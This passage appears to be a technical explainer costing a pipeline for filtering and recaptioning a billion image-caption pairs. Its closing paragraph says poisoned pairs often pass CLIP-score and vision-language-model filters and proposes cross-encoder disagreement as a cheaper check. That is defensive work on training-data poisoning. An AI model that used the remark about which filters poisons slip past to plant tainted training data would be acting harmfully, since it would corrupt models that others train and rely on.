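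For a billion image-caption pairs, a curator could proceed like this:

1. Check the hashes while downloading the images, then remove unusable captions and exact copies.
2. Compute the CLIP embeddings once, and use them for both the duplicate search and the CLIP score. If a fifth of the pairs are near-copies, 800 million remain.
3. Keep the best-fitting 30% by CLIP score, which leaves 240 million.
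4. Ask a vision-language model one question about each remaining pair, which takes about 1,300 GPU-hours instead of 5,600.
5. Recaption the pairs that pass, which takes at most 2,200 GPU-hours instead of 9,200.

Together, these steps would take about 3,900 to 4,100 GPU-hours and cost roughly $13,000 to $14,000. The curator should record the copies' captions before deleting any copies.

The order works less well for security than for quality, because most plausible poisons pass the CLIP score and many also pass a vision-language model's checks. A curator with money for only some expensive checks should probably spend part of it on pairs that two different encoders score very differently. Scoring every pair again with a model like ViT-L/14 would cost about $1,200 to $1,900 per billion pairs, much less than asking a vision-language model one question about each pair.
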